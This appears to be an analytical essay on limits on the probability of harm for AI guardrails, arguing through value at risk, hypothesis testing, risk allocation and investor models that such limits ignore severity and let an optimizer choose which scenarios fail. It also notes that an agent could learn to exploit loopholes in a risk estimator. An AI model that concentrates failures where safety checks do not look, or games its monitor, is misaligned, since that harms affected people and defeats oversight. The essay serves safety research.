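# Severity and selection of harm under a limit on its probability

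## What a limit on the probability of harm says

A limit on the probability of harm is a safety requirement of the form "this system may cause harm of a specified kind with probability at most ε", where ε is a small number such as one in a thousand or one in a million. Safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors contain roughly similar quantitative bounds on risk. In mathematical optimization, the requirement is called a chance constraint. In finance, it appears as a cap on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. Several groups of AI researchers have recently proposed applying such a limit to advanced AI systems and having a computer check it before the system acts.

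The requirement limits the probability of a single event, which either happens or does not. It does not restrict how much damage the event does or the circumstances in which it happens. That may be tolerable when failures come from worn bearings, because nothing selects their timing. It is less obviously tolerable when the limit applies to an optimizer, a program that searches the permitted plans for the one with the highest score.

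### Guaranteed-safe AI

Developers mostly check AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls such tests spot checks, in which a bad result is informative but a clean one may only mean that the testers did not think of the right input or that the system recognized the test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to put a number on the probability of harm instead, as other branches of engineering do. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

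The design has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. One example is a service that synthesizes DNA to order. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and its specification requires the service to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. For each order, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

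The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, where "sound" means that the true probability, relative to the world model, is never higher than the bound. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10, and think strong assurance needs level 8 or above. A verifier that produces a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a formal proof is the special case in which the bound is zero.

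Bounding the probability of harm remains an aim for the most capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative risk bounds among promising research directions, but says that methods at the time could not give strong assurances about frontier systems' behavior.

### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

The most developed proposal for the verifier comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They represent harm as a variable H that equals 1 if the specification is violated and 0 otherwise. Before each action, a check they call a guardrail calculates an upper bound on the probability that H = 1 and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C.

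Nobody knows the true theory of how the world works, and theories that fit the same data can give different probabilities of harm. Suppose ten theories are equally plausible. Nine put the probability of harm from some action at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.5. The average is about 0.05, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action, which would be a bad mistake if the tenth theory were true. Taking the highest estimate among all conceivable theories would be safe, but almost any action is dangerous under some theory, so the guardrail would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among theories that are still plausible given the data.

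The system computes the bound in one of two ways. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, it picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. If the data are not independent, which is the realistic case for an agent that affects what it observes, the system ranks the theories by plausibility. It keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it, and uses the highest harm probability in that set. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With a prior weight of 0.01 on the true theory and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. A small α keeps many theories in the set, which makes the guardrail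 very cautious.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold E. It was meant to imitate cases where something a user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because an agent that runs a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying along the way. A probability limit must therefore specify the period it covers. The experiment also defines harm by a threshold on a quantity, so a payout just above E and one far above it each count as one explosion.

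Other guardrails have the same structure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a non-agentic "Scientist AI" estimate the risk of another AI's proposed actions and reject those above a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a working monitor for agents that use software tools. It intercepts each tool call, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the call would violate a security policy, and blocks the call if the bound is above a global threshold. In the paper's running example, an agent is about to send an outside service text that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates a 0.45 chance that the first is confidential and a 0.25 chance that the second is. Each message passes a threshold of 0.5 on its own, but the chance that at least one is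 confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent and can be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The monitor does not assume independence, so it uses 0.70 and blocks the call.

The newest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), limits how much releasing an answer, instead of withholding it, can increase the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). A separate threshold covers the whole deployment, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that many answers, each acceptable alone, could together exceed it. This second threshold also limits the total probability of harm, because the probability of harm if the system never answers anything is fixed. If that background probability is one in a million and the threshold allows the odds to grow tenfold, the system may raise the probability of harm to at most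 about one in 100,000.

Harm in the 2026 paper is again a true-or-false event that the designers choose. One example is severe mental-health harm to N users of a chatbot. If the designers take "N users" to mean "at least 100 users", then harm to 100 users and harm to 100,000 both count as H = 1.

### The general problem and value at risk

A guardrail only removes options, and the agent then picks whichever remaining option scores best. Together they form a constrained optimization problem, which a little notation makes exact.

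Let a scenario ω be one way in which the uncertain parts of the world may turn out, with its own probability p(ω). A policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions. In each scenario the policy earns a reward R(π, ω) and does an amount of damage L(π, ω). The specification sets a threshold ℓ for the damage, and the harm event is that L exceeds ℓ. The permitted failure probability is ε. The optimizer's problem is then:

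maximize E[R(π, ω)] over all policies π, subject to P(L(π, ω) > ℓ) ≤ ε.

The second half of that line is the probability limit. Value at risk at confidence level 1 − ε, which Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, define as a percentile of the loss distribution, is the smallest number z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε. The equivalence takes two lines:

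P(L > ℓ) ≤ ε ⇔ P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε

P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε ⇔ VaR₁₋ε(L) ≤ ℓ

The first line holds because the two probabilities sum to one. For the second, if ℓ satisfies the condition, the smallest number that satisfies it cannot be larger than ℓ. Conversely, if that smallest number is at most ℓ, then ℓ satisfies the condition too, because P(L ≤ z) never falls as z grows. If a specification is purely yes-or-no, with no scale of damage behind it, set L to 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and take ℓ = 0. (Readers who look up the tutorial should know that it uses ε for the loss threshold and 1 − α for the permitted probability.)

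A safety limit of this form is equivalent to value at risk, so it has the same properties. One that is important here, as Sarykalin and colleagues point out, is that the largest loss beyond the value at risk can grow significantly while the value at risk stays the same.

### What the limit leaves open

The severity gap is that the only fact about the damage that matters to the limit is whether it exceeds ℓ. If every loss above ℓ were multiplied by a thousand, the harm event would occur in the same scenarios with the same probability, so any policy that met the limit would still meet it.

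The selection gap concerns the set of scenarios in which the policy fails. The limit restricts only the total probability of that set, the sum of p(ω) over its members, so any other set with the same total meets the limit equally well. For example, with 10,000 equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.001, a policy may fail in ten scenarios, and there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose them.

Consider an AI system that runs a city's power grid. The harm event is an outage of more than 10,000 home-hours, where one home-hour is one home without power for one hour. The probability that the system causes such an outage on a given day must be at most 0.001. Suppose also that a national election falls on one day in a thousand.

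Policy A fails at random on one day in a thousand, and each failure cuts off 20,000 homes for an hour. Policy B fails at random and equally often, but each failure cuts off 400,000 homes for ten hours. Policy C does the same damage per failure as policy A, but it fails on every election day and on no other day. None of the policies causes an outage on days when it doesn't fail.

| Policy | P(harm) on an average day | 99.9% value at risk | Home-hours lost per failure | P(harm) on an election day |
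| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.001 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.001 | 0 | 4,000,000 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 20,000 | 1 |

All three policies meet the limit, and a verifier that reported only P(harm) would give them the same certificate. Policies A and B differ by a factor of 200 in the size of the harm. Policies A and C differ only in when the harm occurs, and measuring the outages more carefully would not distinguish them, since the number of home-hours is the same. The limit leaves an optimizer to choose among the three by reward, so it will prefer policy B or policy C if either gets slightly more reward than policy A.

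None of this relies on a mistake in the probabilities, though there are many ways to make one. The world model can be wrong, the true theory may have no weight in the prior, a neural network may approximate the bound badly, and an agent may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, a danger that Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems. These difficulties are serious and have a large literature. From here on, we assume that every stated probability is correct and every bound holds, so that we can examine the harm that a true bound still permits.

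The guaranteed-safe framework also doesn't require a single probability. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society could mandate a level of safety by specifying how often per year adverse events of various magnitudes may occur, which they call a societal risk curve. Their formal definition allows this. A specification assigns each policy, under a given world model, a value between 0 and 1, which need not be the probability of one event. They ask that the value be bounded so that a system can satisfy the specification completely.

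Still, even their paper tends to treat harm as a yes-or-no matter. An appendix gives a starting definition of harm in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default when an alternative would have led to a better one. The utilities measure how much worse the outcome is, but the definition uses them only to decide whether harm occurred, so falls of 0.01 and 0.9 below the default can count equally as harm.

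## Which scenarios an optimizer lets fail

Under a probability limit, an optimizer has a fixed total probability of failure to distribute across the scenarios. If it can tell the scenarios apart, a short calculation gives the distribution that yields the most reward.

### The selection rule

Let x(s) be the fraction of the time that the policy fails when scenario s occurs. It is 0 if the policy always acts safely there, 1 if it always fails, and something in between if the policy randomizes. Let g(s) be the gain from failing, which is the reward the policy earns in s by acting unsafely minus the reward it would earn there by acting safely. Assume that the optimizer observes the scenario before it acts, and that its choice in one scenario does not affect what it can earn in another. The reward from acting safely everywhere is then a constant, and the optimizer's problem becomes:

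maximize Σ p(s)·g(s)·x(s), subject to Σ p(s)·x(s) ≤ ε.

Failing throughout scenario s adds p(s)·g(s) to the expected reward and uses up p(s) of the allowance, so the reward gained per unit of allowance is g(s). The optimizer therefore maximizes expected reward by failing in the scenarios with the highest g(s) first, until it has used up ε.

No other order does better. Suppose a policy sometimes fails in scenario t and sometimes acts safely in scenario s, even though g(s) is larger than g(t). Moving a small amount m of failure probability from t to s keeps the total probability of harm the same and raises the expected reward by m·(g(s) − g(t)), so the original policy was not the best one.

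The best policy therefore fails wherever g(s) is above a cutoff, λ, and acts safely wherever g(s) is below it. In a scenario exactly at the cutoff, it may fail part of the time to use up the rest of the allowance. Lowering ε by a small amount reduces the optimizer's reward by about λ times that amount.

An optimizer gains nothing by failing where g(s) is negative, so it may leave some of the allowance unused if failure is rarely beneficial. Usually, though, we should expect it to use nearly all of the allowance. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019), which applies such methods to power systems, likewise predicts that the best solution's probability of failure should be close to ε if that improves performance.

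The severity of the harm does not appear anywhere in this calculation.

### An example with five scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. The permitted failure probability is 0.01.

| Scenario | Probability | Gain from failing | Harm from failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.03 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0.01 | 40 | 500 |
| D | 0.006 | 60 | 3,000 |
| E | 0.004 | 100 | 100,000 |

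The optimizer first takes E, which uses 0.004 of the allowance, and then D, which uses the remaining 0.006. Its expected gain is 0.004 × 100 + 0.006 × 60 = 0.76. The expected harm is 0.004 × 100,000 + 0.006 × 3,000 = 418.

A policy that fails 1% of the time in every scenario, as a machine with a random fault might, also has a 0.01 probability of harm, but its expected gain is only 0.0226 and its expected harm is 4.25. The optimizer causes 98 times as much expected harm under the same limit. A policy that always failed would cause an expected harm of 425, so the optimizer causes 98% of the maximum expected harm while acting safely 99% of the time.

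How much harm the optimizer does depends on which scenarios it can tell apart. Suppose it can tell whether scenario A has occurred but cannot distinguish the other four. Those four have a combined probability of 0.05 and an average gain of 26.2, so the optimizer fails at random in a fifth of the cases where one of them occurs. The expected gain is then 0.262 and the expected harm is about 85. If it cannot tell any of the scenarios apart, the expected harm is again 4.25. A system that can better identify its scenario can therefore do more harm under the same limit, even if its objective gives no weight to harm.

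The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so safe behavior in A, B and C allows failures in D and E. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect in language models, called safety compensation. A common training method gives each answer a score, positive if the answer is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe, and requires the average score to be at most zero. A very safe answer with a score of −10 can then offset an unsafe one with a score of 5. One model in the paper already met the requirement although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and more training under the same requirement did not make it safer. This is only an analogy, because under a probability limit an unusually safe answer counts the same as any other safe answer. A model with half its answers unsafe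 would therefore break any limit below one half.

### The same rule in statistics and in packing

Statisticians have used this rule since the 1930s. Someone testing a hypothesis must decide in advance which observations will lead them to reject it. The test's significance level is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when a particular alternative is true. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the likelihood-ratio test has the most power among all tests with the same significance level (*Neyman-Pearson lemma*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). It rejects the hypothesis for the observations whose probability under the alternative is highest relative to their probability under the hypothesis.

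The safety problem becomes a hypothesis test if failing in a scenario counts as rejecting the hypothesis. The hypothesis is the distribution p(s), and the significance level is ε. The alternative is an artificial distribution proportional to p(s)·g(s). (This requires that no gain is negative, but the optimizer can ignore scenarios where it is.) The ratio of the alternative to the hypothesis is then proportional to g(s), so the most powerful test rejects in exactly the scenarios that the selection rule picks. In the example, failing in D and E is a test at the 1% level with a power of 0.76/2.26, or 34%. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, treat a general form of the lemma, in which the rejection region has to meet several conditions like the one set by ε at once.

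The problem is also equivalent to filling a knapsack of limited size with the objects of greatest total value. If the objects can be cut, the best method is to pack them in descending order of value per unit of size and cut the last one to fit. Here each scenario s is an object of size p(s) and value p(s)·g(s), and the knapsack has size ε. Lindberg (2009), in *Optimal partial hedging in a discrete-time market as a knapsack problem*, works out the correspondence for a seller of options who cannot afford to cover every outcome, and shows that the packing method and the Neyman–Pearson lemma lead to the same solution. Lindberg traces this reading of the lemma, as a ranking by value per unit of size, to J. B. Kadane's 1971 paper *How to burgle if you must*.

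### Whether failures go to rare scenarios

The rule implies only that an optimizer lets the most lucrative cases fail. In the example, those cases were also the rarest and most catastrophic, but this doesn't follow from the rule.

An optimizer has no reason to fail in a scenario just because it is rare. Failing in a rare scenario uses little of the allowance but adds proportionally little to expected reward, so p(s) cancels. If the gains in the example are reversed, so that the gain from failing is 100 in A, 60 in B, 40 in C, 5 in D and 1 in E, the optimizer uses its whole allowance in A, the most common scenario. It then fails about once in every 95 times A occurs. Its expected gain is 1 and the expected harm is 0.02, less than 1/200 of the harm from spreading the failures evenly.

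Failures do often end up in unusual cases, but for a different reason. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) studies optimizers that draw a large sample of scenarios, discard some and meet the requirement in the rest. For a broad class of problems, its theorem bounds the probability of failure in new scenarios regardless of the rule for discarding, so the optimizer can discard whichever scenarios most worsen its result. One example looks for the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contains 2,000 data points. The strip has a width of 6.08 if it must contain them all, 4.32 after a greedy procedure drops ten points, and 2.06 after it drops ninety. For these three strips, the bound on the probability that a new point falls outside is 1.7%, 3.1% and 9.7%.

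Each of the 2,000 points has the same weight in the sample, so a difference in weight cannot explain which ones the procedure drops. It drops outliers because they are the points that make the strip wide. The first ten account for 1.76 of the reduction in width and the next eighty for only 2.26, roughly the pattern one would expect from working down a ranked list. (The match to the selection rule is not exact. Dropping a point helps only if no remaining point lies equally far out, so the gains are not independent of each other.)

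Rarity does matter in two situations. The first is when the policy must fail either always or never in a given scenario. It then cannot fail in any scenario with probability above ε. With the reversed gains, this rules out A and B, and the best remaining choice is to fail throughout C, which has probability exactly 0.01. The expected gain drops from 1 to 0.4, while the expected harm rises from 0.02 to 5.

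This is the version of the knapsack problem in which the traveler cannot divide objects. It is harder to solve exactly, but if the objects are small, packing from the top of the ranking and leaving out the first object that does not fit comes close. Lindberg shows that this loses at most the value of that one object. Scenarios, which are the objects here, can be very small. In a market model with 100 up-or-down steps and a 90% chance of going up each time, no single path has a probability above 0.000027. Each scenario should also have a low probability for an AI system that observes its situation in detail. The system could also divide a common scenario by randomizing, or by failing only when a request arrives in a certain second of the hour.

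The other situation is when the policy can make a single failure arbitrarily large. Lindberg considers an option seller who has too little capital to cover every outcome but can take on unlimited debt. The seller can cover the option in every outcome except one by taking on a huge debt that falls due only in that outcome. To minimize the probability of a shortfall, the seller picks the least likely outcome. By Lindberg's formula, the shortfall there equals the missing capital divided by today's price of a claim that pays one dollar in that outcome. If the seller lacks $1 and the claim costs a tenth of a cent, the shortfall is $1,000. If the claim costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, the shortfall is $1 million. Claims on rarer outcomes are usually cheaper, so in this case the least likely failure also tends to be very large.

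### When the selected failures are catastrophic

If the harm that failure would cause in each scenario is fixed, the optimizer's expected harm is ε times the average of that harm over the scenarios where it fails. If failures were spread evenly, the expected harm would be ε times the average over all scenarios. Selection therefore multiplies the expected harm by the ratio of the first average to the second.

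The factor cannot exceed 1/ε, because no selection can do more harm than failing everywhere. In the example, the maximum is 100 and the optimizer reaches 98. Tightening the limit reduces the most harm an optimizer can do but raises the maximum factor. If ε is one in a million, selected failures could in principle do a million times the expected harm of evenly spread failures.

The factor can be large only if harm is high where the gain is highest, but harm does not have to rise with gain elsewhere. Suppose the gain from failing is 60 in A, 40 in B, 5 in C, 1 in D and 100 in E, so that gain falls as harm rises except in the last scenario. The optimizer fails throughout E and uses the remaining 0.006 of its allowed failure probability in A. Its expected harm is 400, almost as much as before. A designer who checked only the overall correlation between gain and harm could easily miss this.

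In one case from option pricing, a single parameter determines whether gain and harm go together. Föllmer and Leukert, in *Quantile Hedging*, consider the seller of a call option, who must pay the buyer the amount by which a share's final price exceeds an agreed price. With enough starting capital, the seller can cover every outcome by trading. Föllmer and Leukert fix a permitted probability of shortfall and look for the strategy that needs the least capital. The gain from failing in an outcome is the capital saved by leaving it uncovered, per unit of probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this strategy leaves uncovered the outcomes where this saving is largest.

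If the share's growth rate is at most the square of its volatility, the hedge fails in the outcomes where the share ends highest and the seller owes most. In a numerical example with an extremely volatile share over ten years, accepting a 1% chance of shortfall cuts the capital required by 25%, and accepting a 10% chance cuts it by 67%. According to the paper's formulas, the 1% consists of outcomes where the share ends above about 1,570 times its starting price. The hedge is worth nothing in those outcomes, so the seller is short by the whole payout.

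If the growth rate is higher than that, very high share prices become likely enough that covering them costs little relative to the probability it adds. The seller then leaves a middle range of share prices uncovered and pays the largest claims in full. The permitted probability and the type of contract are the same in both cases. Föllmer and Leukert acknowledge that their criterion does not account for the size of the shortfall. Basak and Shapiro later proved that a cap on value at risk can lead an investor to lose more in the worst markets than they would without the cap.

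Outside finance, gain and harm are likely to rise together when precautions sacrifice the most reward in the most dangerous conditions. For an AI system that runs a city's power grid, the safe course in a severe heat wave may be to cut off some neighborhoods in advance, which greatly reduces reward. Running the grid at its limit avoids that loss, but if the grid then fails, people lose power when they most need cooling. On a mild night the system has plenty of spare capacity, so precautions sacrifice little reward and an outage does less damage. An optimizer would therefore allow failures during the heat wave rather than on the mild night. High stakes can have a similar effect even without burdensome precautions. If a system handles transactions of very different sizes, a shortcut on the largest one may earn the most and also lose the most.

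In other cases, the gain from a failure has little connection to the severity of the harm. If the DNA synthesis service charges by the length of the sequence, its gain from failing to refuse an order is the price of the order, and it earns no more from a short sequence that encodes a deadly toxin than from an equally short harmless one. The most profitable failures might then be long sequences of modest danger. But this depends on the service's prices, which could change without any change in the probability limit.

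The objective may already include some of the harm, for instance because the operator has to pay compensation, and this reduces the gain from failing. In the original example, suppose that each unit of harm lowers the reward by 0.001. The net gain from failing then falls from 100 to zero in E, but only from 60 to 57 in D. The optimizer now always fails in D and fails 40% of the time in C, and expected harm drops from 418 to 20. The selection is therefore worst when all the harm falls on people whose losses are not in the objective. An AI whose objective rewarded harm would be a different problem, because harm would then add to the gain from failing.

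### Iterative risk allocation

Some engineers have deliberately built planners that choose where to risk failure. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, start with the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1% over the whole race. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall everywhere is slower than one who passes close to it at the corner, where a tighter line saves time, and stays well away on the straights, where being close gains nothing. They call this risk allocation, which means taking more risk where the reward for it is great and less elsewhere.

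Their algorithm does this for an autonomous underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor. The vehicle gets better data if it travels low, but currents may push it into the ground. The planner has to minimize the average altitude over 20 five-second steps while keeping the probability of hitting the bottom at any point in the mission to at most 0.05. It first gives each step an equal share of the risk, 0.0025, and converts each share into a safety margin above the seafloor. Then it finds the lowest path that stays above the margins.

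At some steps the path does not touch its margin, usually because the vehicle cannot dive fast enough to reach it. Those steps use less than their full share of the risk, so the planner takes most of the unused part and divides it equally among the steps where the path does touch, which makes the margins there thinner. It then computes a new path and repeats the process until the improvement is negligible. The shares always add up to 0.05, and the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so the limit holds throughout.

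Ono and Williams simulated the method with seafloor data from Monterey Bay and the dynamics of a real vehicle, and compared it with two earlier methods. They estimated the actual probability of failure from 100,000 random runs of each plan.

| Method | Average altitude | Probability of failure (limit 0.05) | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | below 0.00001 | 1.9 seconds |
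| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 0.037 | 4.1 seconds |
| Particle Control | 51.1 | 0.085 | 481.2 seconds |

With risk allocation, the planner put a large part of the risk at critical points such as the top of an underwater mountain. Ellipsoidal relaxation, which spreads the risk uniformly over the steps, kept the vehicle nearly twice as high. Particle Control, which optimizes over a small random sample of disturbances, produced a plan that exceeded the risk limit.

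The result is good evidence that a planner will concentrate its failures if its designers let it, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from that concentration. Ellipsoidal relaxation left nearly all of the allowance unused, so some of the improvement must come from taking more risk in total. The same is true of the follow-up, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, in which Ono and Williams averaged results over 237 randomly generated control problems with the same limit of 0.05. Risk allocation had an average cost of 0.0906 and a failure probability of 0.0378, while ellipsoidal relaxation had an average cost of 0.3502 and a failure probability below 0.00001.

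The planner also spreads its risk more than the five-scenario optimizer does. In the five-scenario example, each failure within a scenario brings the same gain, so the optimizer lets the whole scenario fail before it moves to the next. In the control problems, the first bit of risk at a step reduces the safety margin a lot, and each further bit reduces it less. The best plan therefore divides the risk among all the steps where the margin constrains the vehicle, so that a little more risk would bring the same gain at each of them.

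Choosing where this vehicle fails probably does no additional harm. The model treats a collision as a yes-or-no event, and the operator loses roughly the same equipment whether the vehicle hits the top of the mountain or the plain below. The choice could do more harm with the racing car. If the spectators stand at the corner, the fastest plan moves the crashes toward them, while the probability of a crash stays at 0.1%.

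Later work has extended the method to problems of both kinds. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) uses a similar two-stage iterative algorithm to control how uncertainty about a system's state develops. Earlier papers had given every step a constant share of the risk. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* lets several agents divide one risk allowance among themselves. Its examples of large coordination problems include power grid management, where one failure can be far larger than another.

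## How capping the probability of loss can enlarge the loss

In the five-scenario example, each scenario had a fixed amount of harm, and the optimizer chose only which scenarios to fail in. Often an optimizer can also choose how badly to fail, and a probability limit does nothing to keep the failure small. Once an outage on the city's power grid has passed 10,000 home-hours, letting it grow to 4 million uses no more of the permitted failure probability.

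Lawmakers face a similar problem when they set punishments. George Stigler's 1970 article *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse offense marginal deterrence, and a law that punishes every theft equally has none. A probability limit deters an agent from crossing the threshold but provides no marginal deterrence beyond it.

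This explains only why an agent would be indifferent to a larger loss. To prefer a larger loss, the agent has to gain something from it. Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) identified such a gain for investors with a cap on value at risk, who can use money they don't spend on protection in one scenario to buy wealth in another.

### The investor's problem

The investor starts with wealth W₀ and trades until a fixed date, such as the end of the year. Basak and Shapiro assume a complete market, which means the investor can obtain, for any scenario, a claim that pays one dollar if that scenario occurs and nothing otherwise. Choosing an investment strategy then amounts to choosing how many of these claims to hold for each scenario, which determines the investor's wealth if that scenario occurs.

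The claims differ in price even when the scenarios are equally likely. Suppose a boom and a depression each have a probability of 1%. A claim that pays a dollar in the boom might cost half a cent today, and one that pays a dollar in the depression 2.5 cents. The second costs more because people are poorer in a depression and value an extra dollar more. Dividing each price by the probability gives 0.5 for the boom and 2.5 for the depression. This ratio is the state price, ξ, and a high value indicates bad economic times.

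With W for final wealth and F for a floor under it, the investor's problem is:

maximize E[u(W)], subject to E[ξ·W] ≤ W₀ and P(W < F) ≤ ε.

The utility function u describes how much the investor values each level of wealth. It flattens as wealth grows, so the investor dislikes risk, and it becomes infinitely steep near zero, so they avoid ending with nothing. The condition on E[ξ·W] is the budget: the claims may cost no more than the starting wealth. The condition on P(W < F) is the probability limit. (Basak and Shapiro write α for the permitted failure probability, which is ε here as before.)

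### Three regions

The best policy depends on the state price alone:

W = I(yξ) if ξ < ξ₁ (good scenarios)

W = F if ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂ (intermediate scenarios)

W = I(yξ) if ξ ≥ ξ₂ (the worst scenarios, with a total probability of exactly ε)

The number y is the value the investor places on one more dollar of budget. The function I gives the level of wealth at which another dollar in the scenario is worth exactly what it costs. For an investor with logarithmic utility, I(yξ) is 1/(yξ).

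In good scenarios, the investor ends above the floor F anyway and can ignore the limit. In intermediate scenarios, they would end below F without the limit, so they buy just enough claims to reach F. In the worst scenarios, they don't try to reach F and use the same formula as in the good scenarios, which now leaves their wealth far below F.

Basak and Shapiro illustrate this with logarithmic utility, a floor of 90% of starting wealth and ε = 1%. The horizon is one year, the interest rate is 5%, and the market price of risk (the extra return stocks offer per unit of volatility) is 0.4. The boundaries are then ξ₁ = 0.99 and ξ₂ = 2.23, and the three regions have probabilities of about 62%, 37% and 1%. The paper's formulas give the following final wealth per dollar invested.

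| Scenario | State price | No limit | Probability limit | Cap on expected loss | Full insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boom | 0.5 | $2.00 | $1.79 | $1.77 | $1.74 |
| Poor year | 1.5 | $0.67 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Severe recession | 2.0 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.82 | $0.90 |
| Depression | 2.5 | $0.40 | $0.36 | $0.66 | $0.90 |

Full insurance is the case ε = 0, in which the investor must reach the floor in every scenario. Basak and Shapiro propose the cap on expected loss as an alternative, and here it is set at 1% of starting wealth.

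In the depression, the investor with a probability limit ends up with less than the investor with no limit at all.

### Why the worst scenarios, and why the losses deepen

The investor's choice of where to fail follows the selection rule. In a scenario with state price ξ, an investor who is free to fail chooses the wealth w that maximizes u(w) − yξw, the value of the wealth minus what it costs. An investor who must stay at the floor gets u(F) − yξF. The gain from failing is the difference:

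g(ξ) = [u(w) − yξw] − [u(F) − yξF].

If ξ rises slightly, g changes at the rate y·(F − w). The change in w has no first-order effect, because w was already the best choice. This rate is positive wherever the investor would choose to be below the floor, so the gain from failing grows with the state price. The investor therefore fails in the states with the highest state prices, up to a total probability of ε.

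This argument does not depend on the particular shape of u. All investors constrained by the limit leave exactly the same scenarios uninsured, however cautious or rich they are, because ξ₂ depends only on ε and the distribution of state prices. Their preferences affect how much they lose in those scenarios and where the intermediate region begins. Someone who knew ε and the distribution could predict when all of these investors would fail.

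The limit deepens the worst losses because the investor's budget is fixed. Without a limit, the investor in the example would end the year below the floor 28% of the time. Raising wealth to the floor in nearly all of those scenarios costs money, which has to come from scenarios where wealth is not held at the floor. Some comes from the good scenarios, where the investor can spare it, and the rest from the worst ones, where the limit lets wealth fall below the floor. In the example, y rises from 1 to about 1.12, which leaves the investor with 11% less wealth in both regions than without the limit. In the worst 1% of scenarios, they keep an average of 35 cents of each dollar instead of 40.

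A stricter limit makes each remaining failure worse. If the designer raises the floor or lowers ε, the insurance costs more and the investor takes more wealth out of the worst scenarios to pay for it. This effect is bounded because y cannot exceed its value under full insurance, about 1.15 in the example. However small ε becomes, an investor in an uninsured scenario still has at least 87% of the wealth they would have had without the limit.

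Basak and Shapiro prove a general version of the result for investors with constant relative risk aversion in markets where the interest rate and the price of risk are constant. They measure the expected loss below the level to which the investor's wealth drops on entering the worst region, about 40 cents in the example. This expected loss is at least as large with the limit as without it, whether they weight the scenarios by probability or by market price.

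The limit also changes how the investor trades during the year. No outcome in the example lies between 40 and 90 cents, so an investor who is close to the boundary late in the year will finish either at the floor or far below it. They therefore put more money into stocks to try to reach the floor. Halfway through the year, the constrained investor's share in stocks overtakes the unconstrained investor's at some state price between 1.46 and 2.38. If conditions worsen further, the chance of recovery is too small to be worth the bet, and the two investors' portfolios become similar again.

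### A cap on the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro's alternative restores marginal deterrence. It caps the present value of the amount by which wealth falls short of the floor:

E[ξ·(F − W)], counting only scenarios where W < F, may be at most c.

Under this cap, a shortfall of 60 cents counts three times as much toward the limit as a shortfall of 20 cents in the same scenario. The best policy again has three regions, and the investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in the worst one, because protection is most expensive there. But they now buy partial protection there, so they finish those scenarios with at least as much wealth as an investor with no limit. They also never hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks than that investor.

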